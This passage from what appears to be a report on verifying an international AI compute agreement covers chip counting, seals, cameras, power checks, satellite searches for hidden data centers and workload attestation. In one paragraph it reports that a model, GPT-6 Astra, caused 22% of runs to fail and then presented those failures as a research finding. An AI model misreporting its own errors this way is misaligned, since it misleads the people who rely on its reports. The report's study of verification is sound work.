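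A cheat would probably remove whole servers, so reading the numbers of all eight chips in a server doesn't count as eight independent checks. If 1% of the servers are gone, inspecting 38 of them, which should hold 304 chips, gives only a 32% chance of noticing. To reach 95%, the inspectors have to look for 299 different servers.

They also have to decide how to read the numbers. The server's management software can report them in seconds, but the operator controls that software and could make it report false ones. A label on the case is easy to move to another machine. The most reliable method is for a technician to disconnect the server, slide it out and open it so that an inspector can read the number on the chip's own board.

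If checking each server takes 20 minutes, 299 servers would take about 100 hours, or 20 hours for each of five pairs of inspectors. That would be a very tight schedule for an INF team on a short visit, which usually had at most ten people and 24 hours on site, with up to eight more hours if the escort agreed. The IAEA's stocktaking at large nuclear facilities is a better model because it can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, according to Baker. Even that would not be enough for 3,000 servers, which would take each pair 200 hours, or five working weeks.

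The operator also loses computing time. In a rough estimate, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, a site of 100,000 chips would lose about 0.08% of its yearly capacity to one 299-chip sample, and about 1% to monthly samples.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors can avoid repeating much of this work on later visits by sealing what they have already checked. After reading the chips in a server, an inspector closes the case with a numbered seal that shows damage if anyone opens the case, then photographs the seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit and matches the photograph, the earlier reading still holds. The IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

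Seals suit stored nuclear material better than working computers, which need repairs. If 1% of a site's 12,500 servers need repair each month, technicians will legitimately break 125 seals a month. The operator would have to log each repair and keep the old parts, and someone would have to apply a new seal. Someone could secretly remove a chip during a repair, so an inspector or a camera should watch the repair bench.

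Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. They expect inspectors to install their own cameras, because the operator could tamper with the existing ones. On each visit, an inspector checks that the camera still faces the right racks, that the seal on its housing is intact and that the recording has no gaps. If 40 minutes of footage are missing, for example, the inspector can open a new sample of the servers that were in view.

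Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and found that international inspection bodies use remote monitoring equipment like this at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. They suggest that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors to investigate anomalies, make routine visits to the most important sites and respond to requests from governments.

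### Finding chips that are not on the list

Sampling from the declared list can't reveal undeclared chips, however large the sample, because inspectors only ask to see chips on the list. An operator that has 105,000 chips but declares only 100,000 could produce every chip requested and pass every time.

To find the other 5,000 chips, inspectors pick random positions in the server rooms, read the serial numbers of the chips there and look for them on the list. The extra chips make up 4.8% of those in the building, so 62 of these floor checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* provides an arms-control precedent. It gives inspectors the right to confirm both the declared numbers and the absence of any other treaty-limited item at the site. Inspectors should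 also count the servers in each room, because an extra chip with a copy of a declared serial number would pass a floor check.

Floor checks only work in rooms that the inspectors know about. Baker suggests looking inside areas that supposedly hold no chips, using equipment that can detect chips, and leaving cameras there. Cables can also lead to a hidden room, so a network technician compares them with the operator's diagram and follows any that the diagram leaves out. If a thick bundle of optical fiber enters a wall and the plan shows only a storeroom behind it, inspectors have good reason to check the storeroom.

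Tracing cables also shows which chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could check this layout without seeing any code. The technician would have to identify the network equipment as well as the cables, since an operator can set a fast connection to run slowly during the visit and change it back later.

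Electricity provides a separate check, because a chip can't compute without it. In an illustrative case, each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling:

| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| Hidden | 5,000 | 7 MW |
| **Total** | **105,000** | **147 MW** |

The hidden chips are enough for the 180-day training run described earlier, yet they add only 5% to the site's electricity use, and a hot week or a busy month could add as much. The operator could also offset the increase by running the declared chips a little slower. If each declared chip drew 1.33 kilowatts, the whole site would use the 140 megawatts that the inspectors expected. Inspectors can therefore learn little from a single meter for the site unless they also know how heavily the declared chips were used.

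Power checks and floor checks are much harder to beat together than either is alone. Separate meters for each hall help reveal hidden chips if they are all in one place. Suppose the site has ten halls that should use 14 megawatts each. Putting all 5,000 hidden chips in one hall would raise its use to 21 megawatts. Spreading them evenly would add only 0.7 megawatts per hall, but the chips would then be among the declared ones, where floor checks could find them. Floor checks can't reach a secret room, but the room would need its own 7-megawatt supply. To find that supply, an electrician would trace the wiring from the grid connection and the backup generators to each hall, looking for a branch that bypasses the meters.

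### The factory gate at Votkinsk

After counting the chips, inspectors also have to watch what leaves the site. The INF Treaty provides the best evidence of how well people without rare technical skills can do this. A plant in Votkinsk, northeast of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

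From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors could guard the gate day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could never enter the plant. They had the right to weigh, measure and scan any railcar that could hold an SS-20. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and look inside its open canister. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The Americans at Votkinsk were mostly military and contractor inspectors, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. They didn't need to know how to design a missile, because specialists and negotiators had already worked out which measurements would distinguish the two missile types. The inspectors had to take those measurements correctly and not let anyone rush them.

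The specialised equipment caused more trouble. CargoScan, a giant X-ray machine for railcars, was still not working a year after the inspectors arrived. In June 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings, the Americans had to deliver and test the machine, and Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and procedures. In March 1990, a missile left the plant while the two sides were arguing over whether CargoScan was ready. Lifflander (2015) calls this "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point for the treaty. Monitoring continued until May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

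Baker's review found no known major failure of the INF verification system. That is encouraging, although nobody can know whether the inspectors at the gate deterred cheating or the Soviet Union never meant to smuggle out an SS-20. Russia later developed a missile that the United States judged to be a violation. US officials accused Russia about five years after development began, long after the inspectors had left Votkinsk.

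A data center's gate would be harder to guard than the one at Magna, where Soviet inspectors could ignore undeclared cargo unless it was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. A single AI chip on its board fits in a rucksack, and an employee who carried out three a day would remove more than 1,000 in a year. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides monitored them. That may be true for truckloads of servers, but guards would have to search bags, rubbish bins and crates of spare parts to stop the employee.

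Watching the gate is also less useful at a data center, because a trained model can leave through a fiber-optic cable, whereas a missile had to leave Votkinsk by rail before the army could deploy it. Guards can show that the chips stayed inside, but not what anyone did with them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same group of GPUs can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge what the work makes possible as well as which equipment is present. INF inspectors could use the same 20-centimetre difference for almost 13 years, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision because capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

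### What could start now, and what one draft treaty would require

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that a chip register and physical counts were highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of gates within two years. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in 2026, describes in-person inspections as possible almost immediately with current technology. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart are much less confident about using power readings to tell what chips are doing. A state could disguise training as inference by slowing it by 20%, and could easily tolerate the delay.

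MIRI researchers turned these ideas into treaty language in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest runs of recent years, and require approval for those above 10^22. The United States and China would initially lead the organisation in charge. Any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. For these facilities, governments would have to:

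- submit a register within 120 days with the location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch
- treat broken chips as working ones until the organisation has supervised their destruction
- accept continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic
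- switch chips off, and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, if no available method can show that their use is permitted

The 14-day rule would make the gate guard's job easier, because a chip without an approved transfer has to stay, whatever the reason for moving it. The 120-day deadline looks ambitious for a first inventory.

Continuous monitoring would be intrusive, but Scher and colleagues point out that governments already accept it elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Under the draft, foreign inspectors could have less physical access to military and intelligence sites and rely more on automated equipment there. The researchers admit that this unequal treatment might seem unfair. It would also mean relying most on equipment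 at the sites where inspectors had the fewest chances to check it for tampering.

### Writing the report and judging what is odd

INF inspectors wrote their report before they left, within four hours of finishing the inspection. An inspector and an escort both signed each measurement when they took it, so neither government could dispute the number later. The escort photographed anything that remained unclear, and the report included the photo and the host's explanation. Data-center inspectors could do the same with serial numbers, broken seals and meter readings. If they can't find a chip after a two-hour search, they should record that, without concluding that the operator stole it. A record like this doesn't require technical expertise, and it gives the people judging the case reliable evidence.

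| Task | Who could carry it out | What would need an expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers and counting servers | Ordinary staff | A board that differs from the reference photograph |
| Opening servers | Technicians | A component that nobody on the team recognises |
| Checking seals and cameras | Ordinary staff | A seal that may be a good copy |
| Comparing the building with its plan | Ordinary staff | A space that the operator can't explain |
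| Tracing power and network cables | Technicians | Equipment with an unclear purpose |
| Reading and comparing power meters | Technicians | A gap that weather and workload don't explain |
| Watching the gate | Ordinary staff | A scan that the guards can't interpret |

The hardest question on a visit is whether someone has altered a chip or its board. An operator could put an expensive chip's label on a cheaper one, change the built-in software that reports the serial number, or add a small part that lets data bypass a monitoring device. Inspectors without specialist training can compare a board with a photograph and notice an extra component, but they can't tell whether it is a repair, a manufacturer's revision or a way to cheat. Telling these apart requires a chip-security specialist, who may need to examine the board in a laboratory.

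If 1% of the 299 boards in a sample look odd, the specialist has about three to examine. Obtaining them could be harder than examining them, because the draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or electronic storage devices from facilities that carry out monitored training. Boards often have small memory chips that hold their built-in software. Either the treaty would need an exception for suspect boards, or the specialist would have to bring the necessary equipment to the site.

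## Finding data centers that were not declared

Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about, so verifying the last of Baker and colleagues' four claims, that no large collection of undeclared chips exists, depends on a search from outside. The chip ledger may give analysts a reason to look, such as several thousand chips unaccounted for, but it won't show where the chips are. Analysts have to find a building, estimate how much computing it could hold, and decide whether the evidence justifies asking a government to let inspectors in.

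Epoch AI, a research group, already runs a public version of this search for its database of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how staff find and measure the sites. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei never hid the campus, so the study is much stronger evidence of how well outsiders can measure a site than of whether they could find a secret one.

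### Making a list of places to look

Analysts first use documents to narrow the search to a county or an industrial park, because satellite images of a whole region are either expensive or low in resolution. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.18 million square kilometres, and commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, one pass over the region would cost almost $18 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel is ten metres across, so analysts can see cleared land and large roofs but not the equipment on those roofs.

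Permits are among the most useful documents. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Sixty generators of 3 megawatts (MW) would suggest a site of about 180 MW. The site could be larger, because the biggest AI data centers increasingly have less backup power than their peak demand, according to Epoch AI. Grid operators and utilities also publish information about large new connections. In Memphis, the local utility labelled a satellite image to show which substations would supply xAI's Colossus data center and how much power two of them could deliver. Equipment orders can also help, since a large site needs transformers, chillers and generators. The contractors who install this equipment often advertise their work.

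Other leads come from people. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a report from unnamed insiders that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. An analyst can use that number to estimate how large the site must be. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, 160,000 chips need 240 MW, or between three and four buildings like Huawei's at Horinger. A site with room for only one such building would be too small to match the report.

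Horinger was extensively documented in public. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. A government building a secret site would publish none of this, and it would also have to keep the utility, the contractors and local officials quiet. In a district that normally publishes permits, a huge building without any paperwork would be a good reason to buy a satellite image.

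### Reading the images

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. These signs vary between countries. Chinese operators often put a roof over the substation, as do some in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is hard on outdoor equipment.

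The Horinger campus shows why cooling units matter most. Its three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but Cottier and Bye found far fewer cooling towers in the north zone than in the other two. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space, and all of it becomes heat. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the north zone from their estimate and counted four apparently complete buildings in the south and west zones.

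A finished building may still be empty. In an image from March 2026, one building at Horinger had its cooling towers, but no water vapor rose from them and a crane stood over the roof. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists it as not yet running at full capacity. By May the crane was gone, cars were parked outside, and some of the fans had colored fringes. Satellite cameras often record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan's blades appear in a different position in each color, which produces the fringes. Epoch AI changed the building's status to operational based on this evidence.

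Heat can be another sign of activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a verifier could hardly fly a drone over a rival's territory without permission. Satellites don't need permission, but their thermal images are much coarser. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish details down to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show useful patterns in buildings but leaves testing to future research. Factories also give off heat, so a verifier would need other evidence to tell whether a warm roof belonged to a data center.

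Images are especially good for catching false statements about construction. Khazna, an Emirati company, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered plane in 2025 showed 35. The plane could fly there because the United States is an open country, but a satellite could have photographed the same turbines in any country.

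### From fans to chips

To estimate the *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment can use, analysts work backwards from the heat that the cooling system can remove:

IT power = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The *cooling overhead* is slightly more than 1, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

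The result was much worse when the analysts misidentified the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that was far too much for a building of that size. If the same mistake had turned 40 megawatts into 80, the wrong figure might have gone into the database.

For the four buildings at Horinger, the cooling model gives 286 MW. Next, the analyst has to allow for empty racks. About 76% of racks in the wider Horinger development area are in use, according to a report that Epoch AI relies on, which brings the figure down to about 216 MW. One of the four buildings was not yet running, so the three others had about 170 MW between them. The last step is a division:

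number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and network

Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 170 MW supports about 113,000 chips. To work out which chips they were, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that 105,000 were Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 were older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and all the chips together are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

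The 90% confidence range around that number runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and uncertainty about the chips widens the range further. Assuming that the three buildings were full, with nothing else changed, would raise the estimate from 113,000 chips to about 149,000.

Suppose nobody had declared Horinger. The training run in the first section would take 90 days on 10,000 chips roughly as fast as an H100. At Horinger it would take 11 days by the central estimate of the site's computing capacity, 25 days by the low estimate and 6 by the high one. Any of these would justify requesting an inspection, so the analyst need not spend another month improving the estimate. Precision matters much more for a suspected site with an estimated 4,000 chips, which might hold 2,000 or 8,000.

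The request would still have to give evidence that the building probably contains AI chips. Huawei's documents provided some of that evidence at Horinger. At another large site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Satellite images can show that a building is large and hot, but they rarely show who rents it.

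### How much the public search misses

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, so Epoch AI knows roughly how much capacity its database is missing, but not where it is.

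The chance of finding a hidden site could be higher or lower than the 46% coverage figure. Most of the missing data centers are ones that nobody has tried to hide and that Epoch AI hasn't added, partly because it gives priority to the largest. A team with more money could add many of them. But the sites already in the database were unusually easy to find because companies had often announced them, and a state that wanted to hide a site wouldn't announce it.

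In China, a search for undeclared data centers would start from uncertain estimates of existing capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. It mapped more than 1,000 data centers there, with a total capacity above 24 gigawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips would need about 14 megawatts, less than 0.1% of that capacity, so nobody could notice it in national totals.

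Such a site would also be too small for the usual methods. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial buildings. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50 MW is enough for more than 35,000 chips, which could finish the 90-day run in about 25 days. A state could commit a large violation in a building that satellite analysts would have no particular reason to examine. Newer chips make this easier because each one does more work. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s could replace the 10,000 H100s and would need only about 8 MW.

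Some large sites are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but a prover might accept the extra cost. It could also put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, where a few more megawatts would be hard to notice, or on a military base, which publishes no permits and has its own guards. Moving underground would hide the building, but the operator would still have to remove the heat. Carrying away 14 MW by warming water 5 degrees would take about 670 litres per second. If the operator discharged that water into a large river, an ordinary photograph would show nothing unusual.

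### Handing the images to a model

The Federation of American Scientists calls imagery analysis "a complicated art", and its report's author had years of professional experience. A verifier checking thousands of buildings would struggle to hire enough analysts that experienced. AI models may now be able to do part of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

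The finding makes the skill less scarce, particularly for the routine steps in the middle of the job. Models could search permit databases in many languages, count fans and prepare a first estimate for every candidate site. One experienced analyst could then review the work of many models instead of measuring a few sites. Even so, the difference between a contractor and an employee matters here, because someone usually checks a contractor's work.

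An earlier round of the same testing shows the kind of mistake that person would have to catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones involving judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A model that mistook condensers for cooling towers might similarly report its error as the discovery of a gigawatt data center.

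Finding a site that a government has disguised is also a different job from analyzing a known one. The government can test its disguise on the same models. It could photograph the site from above, show the pictures to the best available model, and keep changing the roof until the model classifies the building as a warehouse. Specialists would still have to anticipate tactics that appear in none of the examples.

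### What only a state can add

Public researchers can't tell how far ahead of them intelligence agencies are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing power, but can't confirm that it does. States have more ways to look. Military satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Signals intelligence can intercept an official's complaint about a late delivery of electrical transformers. A human source inside a ministry might know what a building is for, which a photograph of the roof can't show.

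Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is a partly encouraging precedent. Iran built it inside a mountain, but the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, before it had begun operating. American officials said they had been following the project for years. But an enrichment plant takes a long time to build and fill with centrifuges, and a state could install several thousand AI chips in an existing tunnel much faster.

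Few people can do this work, and an international inspectorate could not simply hire them. A body that includes the United States and China can't run spies in either country. It can employ its own imagery analysts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and receive tips from governments. But a government may refuse to say how it learned of a site, since the answer could expose an informant or an intercepted phone line. The inspectorate would then have to decide whether to act on a claim its staff can't fully check, from a government that may want the inspection so it can learn about a rival's military base.

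The country under suspicion has reasons to refuse inspectors access even if it is innocent. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that the same access that reassures the other side can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a later crisis. Better analysis worsens this problem by letting inspectors learn more from whatever they are allowed to see.

### People who know about the site

An electrician who wired an undeclared data center, or an engineer who noticed that a training run was missing from the declaration, could quickly tell the verifier more than analysts might learn in a year. A whistleblower program would have to give them a way to reach the verifier without their employer's permission, and a reason to believe that doing so won't ruin their lives.

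The case of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, shows how an insider's claims can be tested and how badly whistleblower protection can fail. In 1986 he gave photographs of the plant to the *Sunday Times*, which had nuclear experts examine them and question him about the equipment before it published. By the time the story ran, an Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others seized him and took him back to Israel. He spent 18 years in prison.

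A law against dismissing whistleblowers would not have helped him. When the employer is a state, protection may have to include a new home abroad for the informant and their family, arranged before the verifier acts. Inspectors also have to avoid revealing who the informant is. If only four people know about a room and the team walks straight to it, the government can narrow its suspects to those four. The team could instead visit several buildings that month, including this one, and reach the room while routinely comparing the walls with the plan.

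Informants can also be wrong, or lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had biological weapons laboratories on trucks. American officials used his story to argue for war, although their analysts had to rely mainly on German reports of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took, but analysts dismissed it as a possible attempt to deceive the satellites. Curveball later admitted he had made the story up.

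An investigator looking for undeclared AI chips would first ask an informant what they saw personally and what they heard from others, then look for details that the verifier can check. The best evidence would be a photograph of serial numbers, because a liar could hardly have guessed 50 numbers that match chips missing from the ledger. An address and the date when an electrical transformer arrived can be compared with satellite images. Ordinary staff can match the serial numbers, but the interviewer needs long experience with people who are frightened, make things up or have been sent to mislead.

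### Many small sites

Large sites should be hard to hide because thousands of chips in one place need a strong power supply and a way to get rid of heat, and both require equipment that is difficult to cover. Construction also gives warning. At Horinger, 20 months passed between land clearing and the first sign that a building was operating. A prover can avoid much of this by dividing the chips among smaller existing buildings.

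Until recently, network speeds made that impractical. Chips training one model have to keep combining the changes they make to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes. Sites that exchanged updates every ten seconds would each need a connection of about 1.6 terabits a second. With one exchange an hour, they would each need about 4.4 gigabits a second, which a business can rent. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes exchanges less frequent by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

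Memory limits how far the prover can divide the work in this way. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a full copy of the trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would therefore be feasible. Each site would use about 0.7 MW, no more than many hospitals, and an analyst could not identify it by its cooling equipment.

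China has already built a network that could connect such sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network that joins 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data-center services and is repeating a claim about the project, so the number deserves caution. But the argument would hold even if the efficiency were much lower. If dispersal wasted 30% of the chips' work, the 90-day run would take 129 days, a delay that a patient government could accept.

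Dispersal makes other kinds of detection easier, because twenty sites need more technicians, landlords and deliveries than one. If each person who understands the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 18% with 20 such people and 87% with 200. A careful government would try to keep the number low by telling local staff that they were running a weather model, and people chosen for loyalty may have a chance well below 1%. The prover still has to get 10,000 chips without leaving a gap in the ledger. For dispersed sites, that gap is probably a better lead than satellite imagery.

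### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a hidden data center is much less conclusive than finding one, and its strength as evidence depends on the quality of the search. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site. If a search that would find such a site 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%. If a search that would find it only 30% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 15%.

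Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for AI data centers. The verifier could get a better idea by testing its own analysts. A cooperating country would choose some real sites, keep them off every list given to the analysts, and perhaps disguise a few. If the analysts found 12 out of 20, the verifier would have a rough detection rate for that kind of site. That rate would be less informative about a data center hidden in a military tunnel, and the verifier would need to repeat the test as methods of hiding improved.

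Technical evidence can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

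An AI agreement would probably limit the number of inspections too, so skilled analysts would matter most in choosing which sites to inspect. If software flagged 50 buildings and one of them held a secret data center, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 14% chance of including it. If analysts narrowed the list to the ten most suspicious buildings without losing the right one, the chance would rise to 70%, or 30% with only three inspections.

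## Recording what the chips are used for

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it still has to find out what they compute. *Workload attestation* is hard-to-forge evidence of what a given set of chips computed at a given time. The verifier would use it to test two of Baker and colleagues' four claims: that the declared uses are accurate, and that the declared chips ran no other large job.

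A verifier who could read everything on the machines would learn what the chips are used for, but would also see the prover's model weights and its customers' private conversations. Most proposals therefore have equipment record everything in a form that the verifier can't read, and the prover later opens a small random sample.

### Sealing a record without showing it

A *hash* is a short code that a public formula computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter gives a code that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

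The prover makes a *commitment* to a file by handing over its hash. If the verifier receives the hash on Monday and asks for the file on Friday, it can hash the file itself, and any change since Monday will produce a different code. But a hash alone may not hide the contents of a short or predictable file. A verifier that knew a file contained either "training" or "inference" could hash both words and see which one matched. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

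The recording device adds a *digital signature* to its hashes because a hash alone does not show who produced it. The signature uses the same kind of private and public keys that let a chip prove its identity in a location check. A prover would need the device's private key to replace the device's hashes with hashes of invented traffic.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines these tools into one design. Network taps record the work, and recomputation checks the record by running a sample of the work again. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and no one has yet built the complete system and tested it against attacks.

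When a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the request travels along an optical fiber to a *pod*, a group of a few hundred chips with its own fast internal network. A glass splitter on the fiber sends part of the light to a tap and the rest to the chips, so both receive the request. The tap gathers the passing data into groups without interpreting it, hashes each group and signs the hash. The chatbot's answer leaves by the same fiber, and the tap processes it the same way.

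Only the hashes leave the building, and another splitter gives the prover a copy of them on the way out. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Cankaya would not let the tap send the time, because a dishonest tap could hide a message in the last digits. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives.

The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a *manifest*, an index that might list hashes 5,001 to 5,004 as covering the answer to request 88. The storage is manageable for a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer together take up 10 kilobytes, the fleet produces 170 terabytes a day, enough to fill about nine large hard disks. File transfers and other traffic on the same fibers could make the total many times larger.

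Three weeks later, the verifier picks hash 5,002 at random. The prover has to submit the original traffic, the manifest entry and the job's settings to a *secure evaluation cluster*, a few isolated machines inside the data center that examine confidential records and release only an agreed answer. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer for the cluster. Each computer checks that the traffic matches the hash, reassembles the request and arranges a rerun of the declared model. The machine that runs the model receives the customer's question but not the recorded answer, so it can't copy that answer.

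Software then checks whether the job was inference, whether the model is on the permitted list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. If all three computers produce the same result, the cluster releases it to both sides in a message that, for a permitted request, could contain only "5,002".

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If recomputation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the cluster and the parties have to investigate.

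If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records are false, by the same formula as for serial numbers. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is what 200 chips can do, and they would need more than 12 years to complete the 90-day training run from the first section. This comparison holds only if the random selection gives more weight to bigger jobs. Otherwise, a prover could declare one enormous job as a single request, and the verifier would almost certainly never pick it.

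Sampling also can't find work that has no record. Chips could train a model during quiet hours and keep the result in their own memory, without sending anything past the tap. One response is to compare the work the pod could have done with the work in the records. If its chips could have processed 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) in a day and the records show only 60 billion, the remaining capacity may have been used for secret work, or it may have sat idle because customer demand was low.

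Another response is a *memory challenge*. The verifier fills the pod's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it back under a tight deadline. A machine that holds the data can read it in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another machine adds one or two microseconds. If the answers arrive in time, the memory had no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill a pod's working memory and hours to fill its solid-state drives. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

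### Chips, cables and power meters

The chips themselves could provide the evidence. When a chip with suitable security features starts up, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the result with a key installed at the factory. The verifier compares that hash with the hash of approved software. This needs no extra equipment in the data center and reveals no weights or customer data. But the hash identifies only the software. The same approved training program can produce a permitted or a forbidden model, so the chip would also have to record the data and the size of the job.

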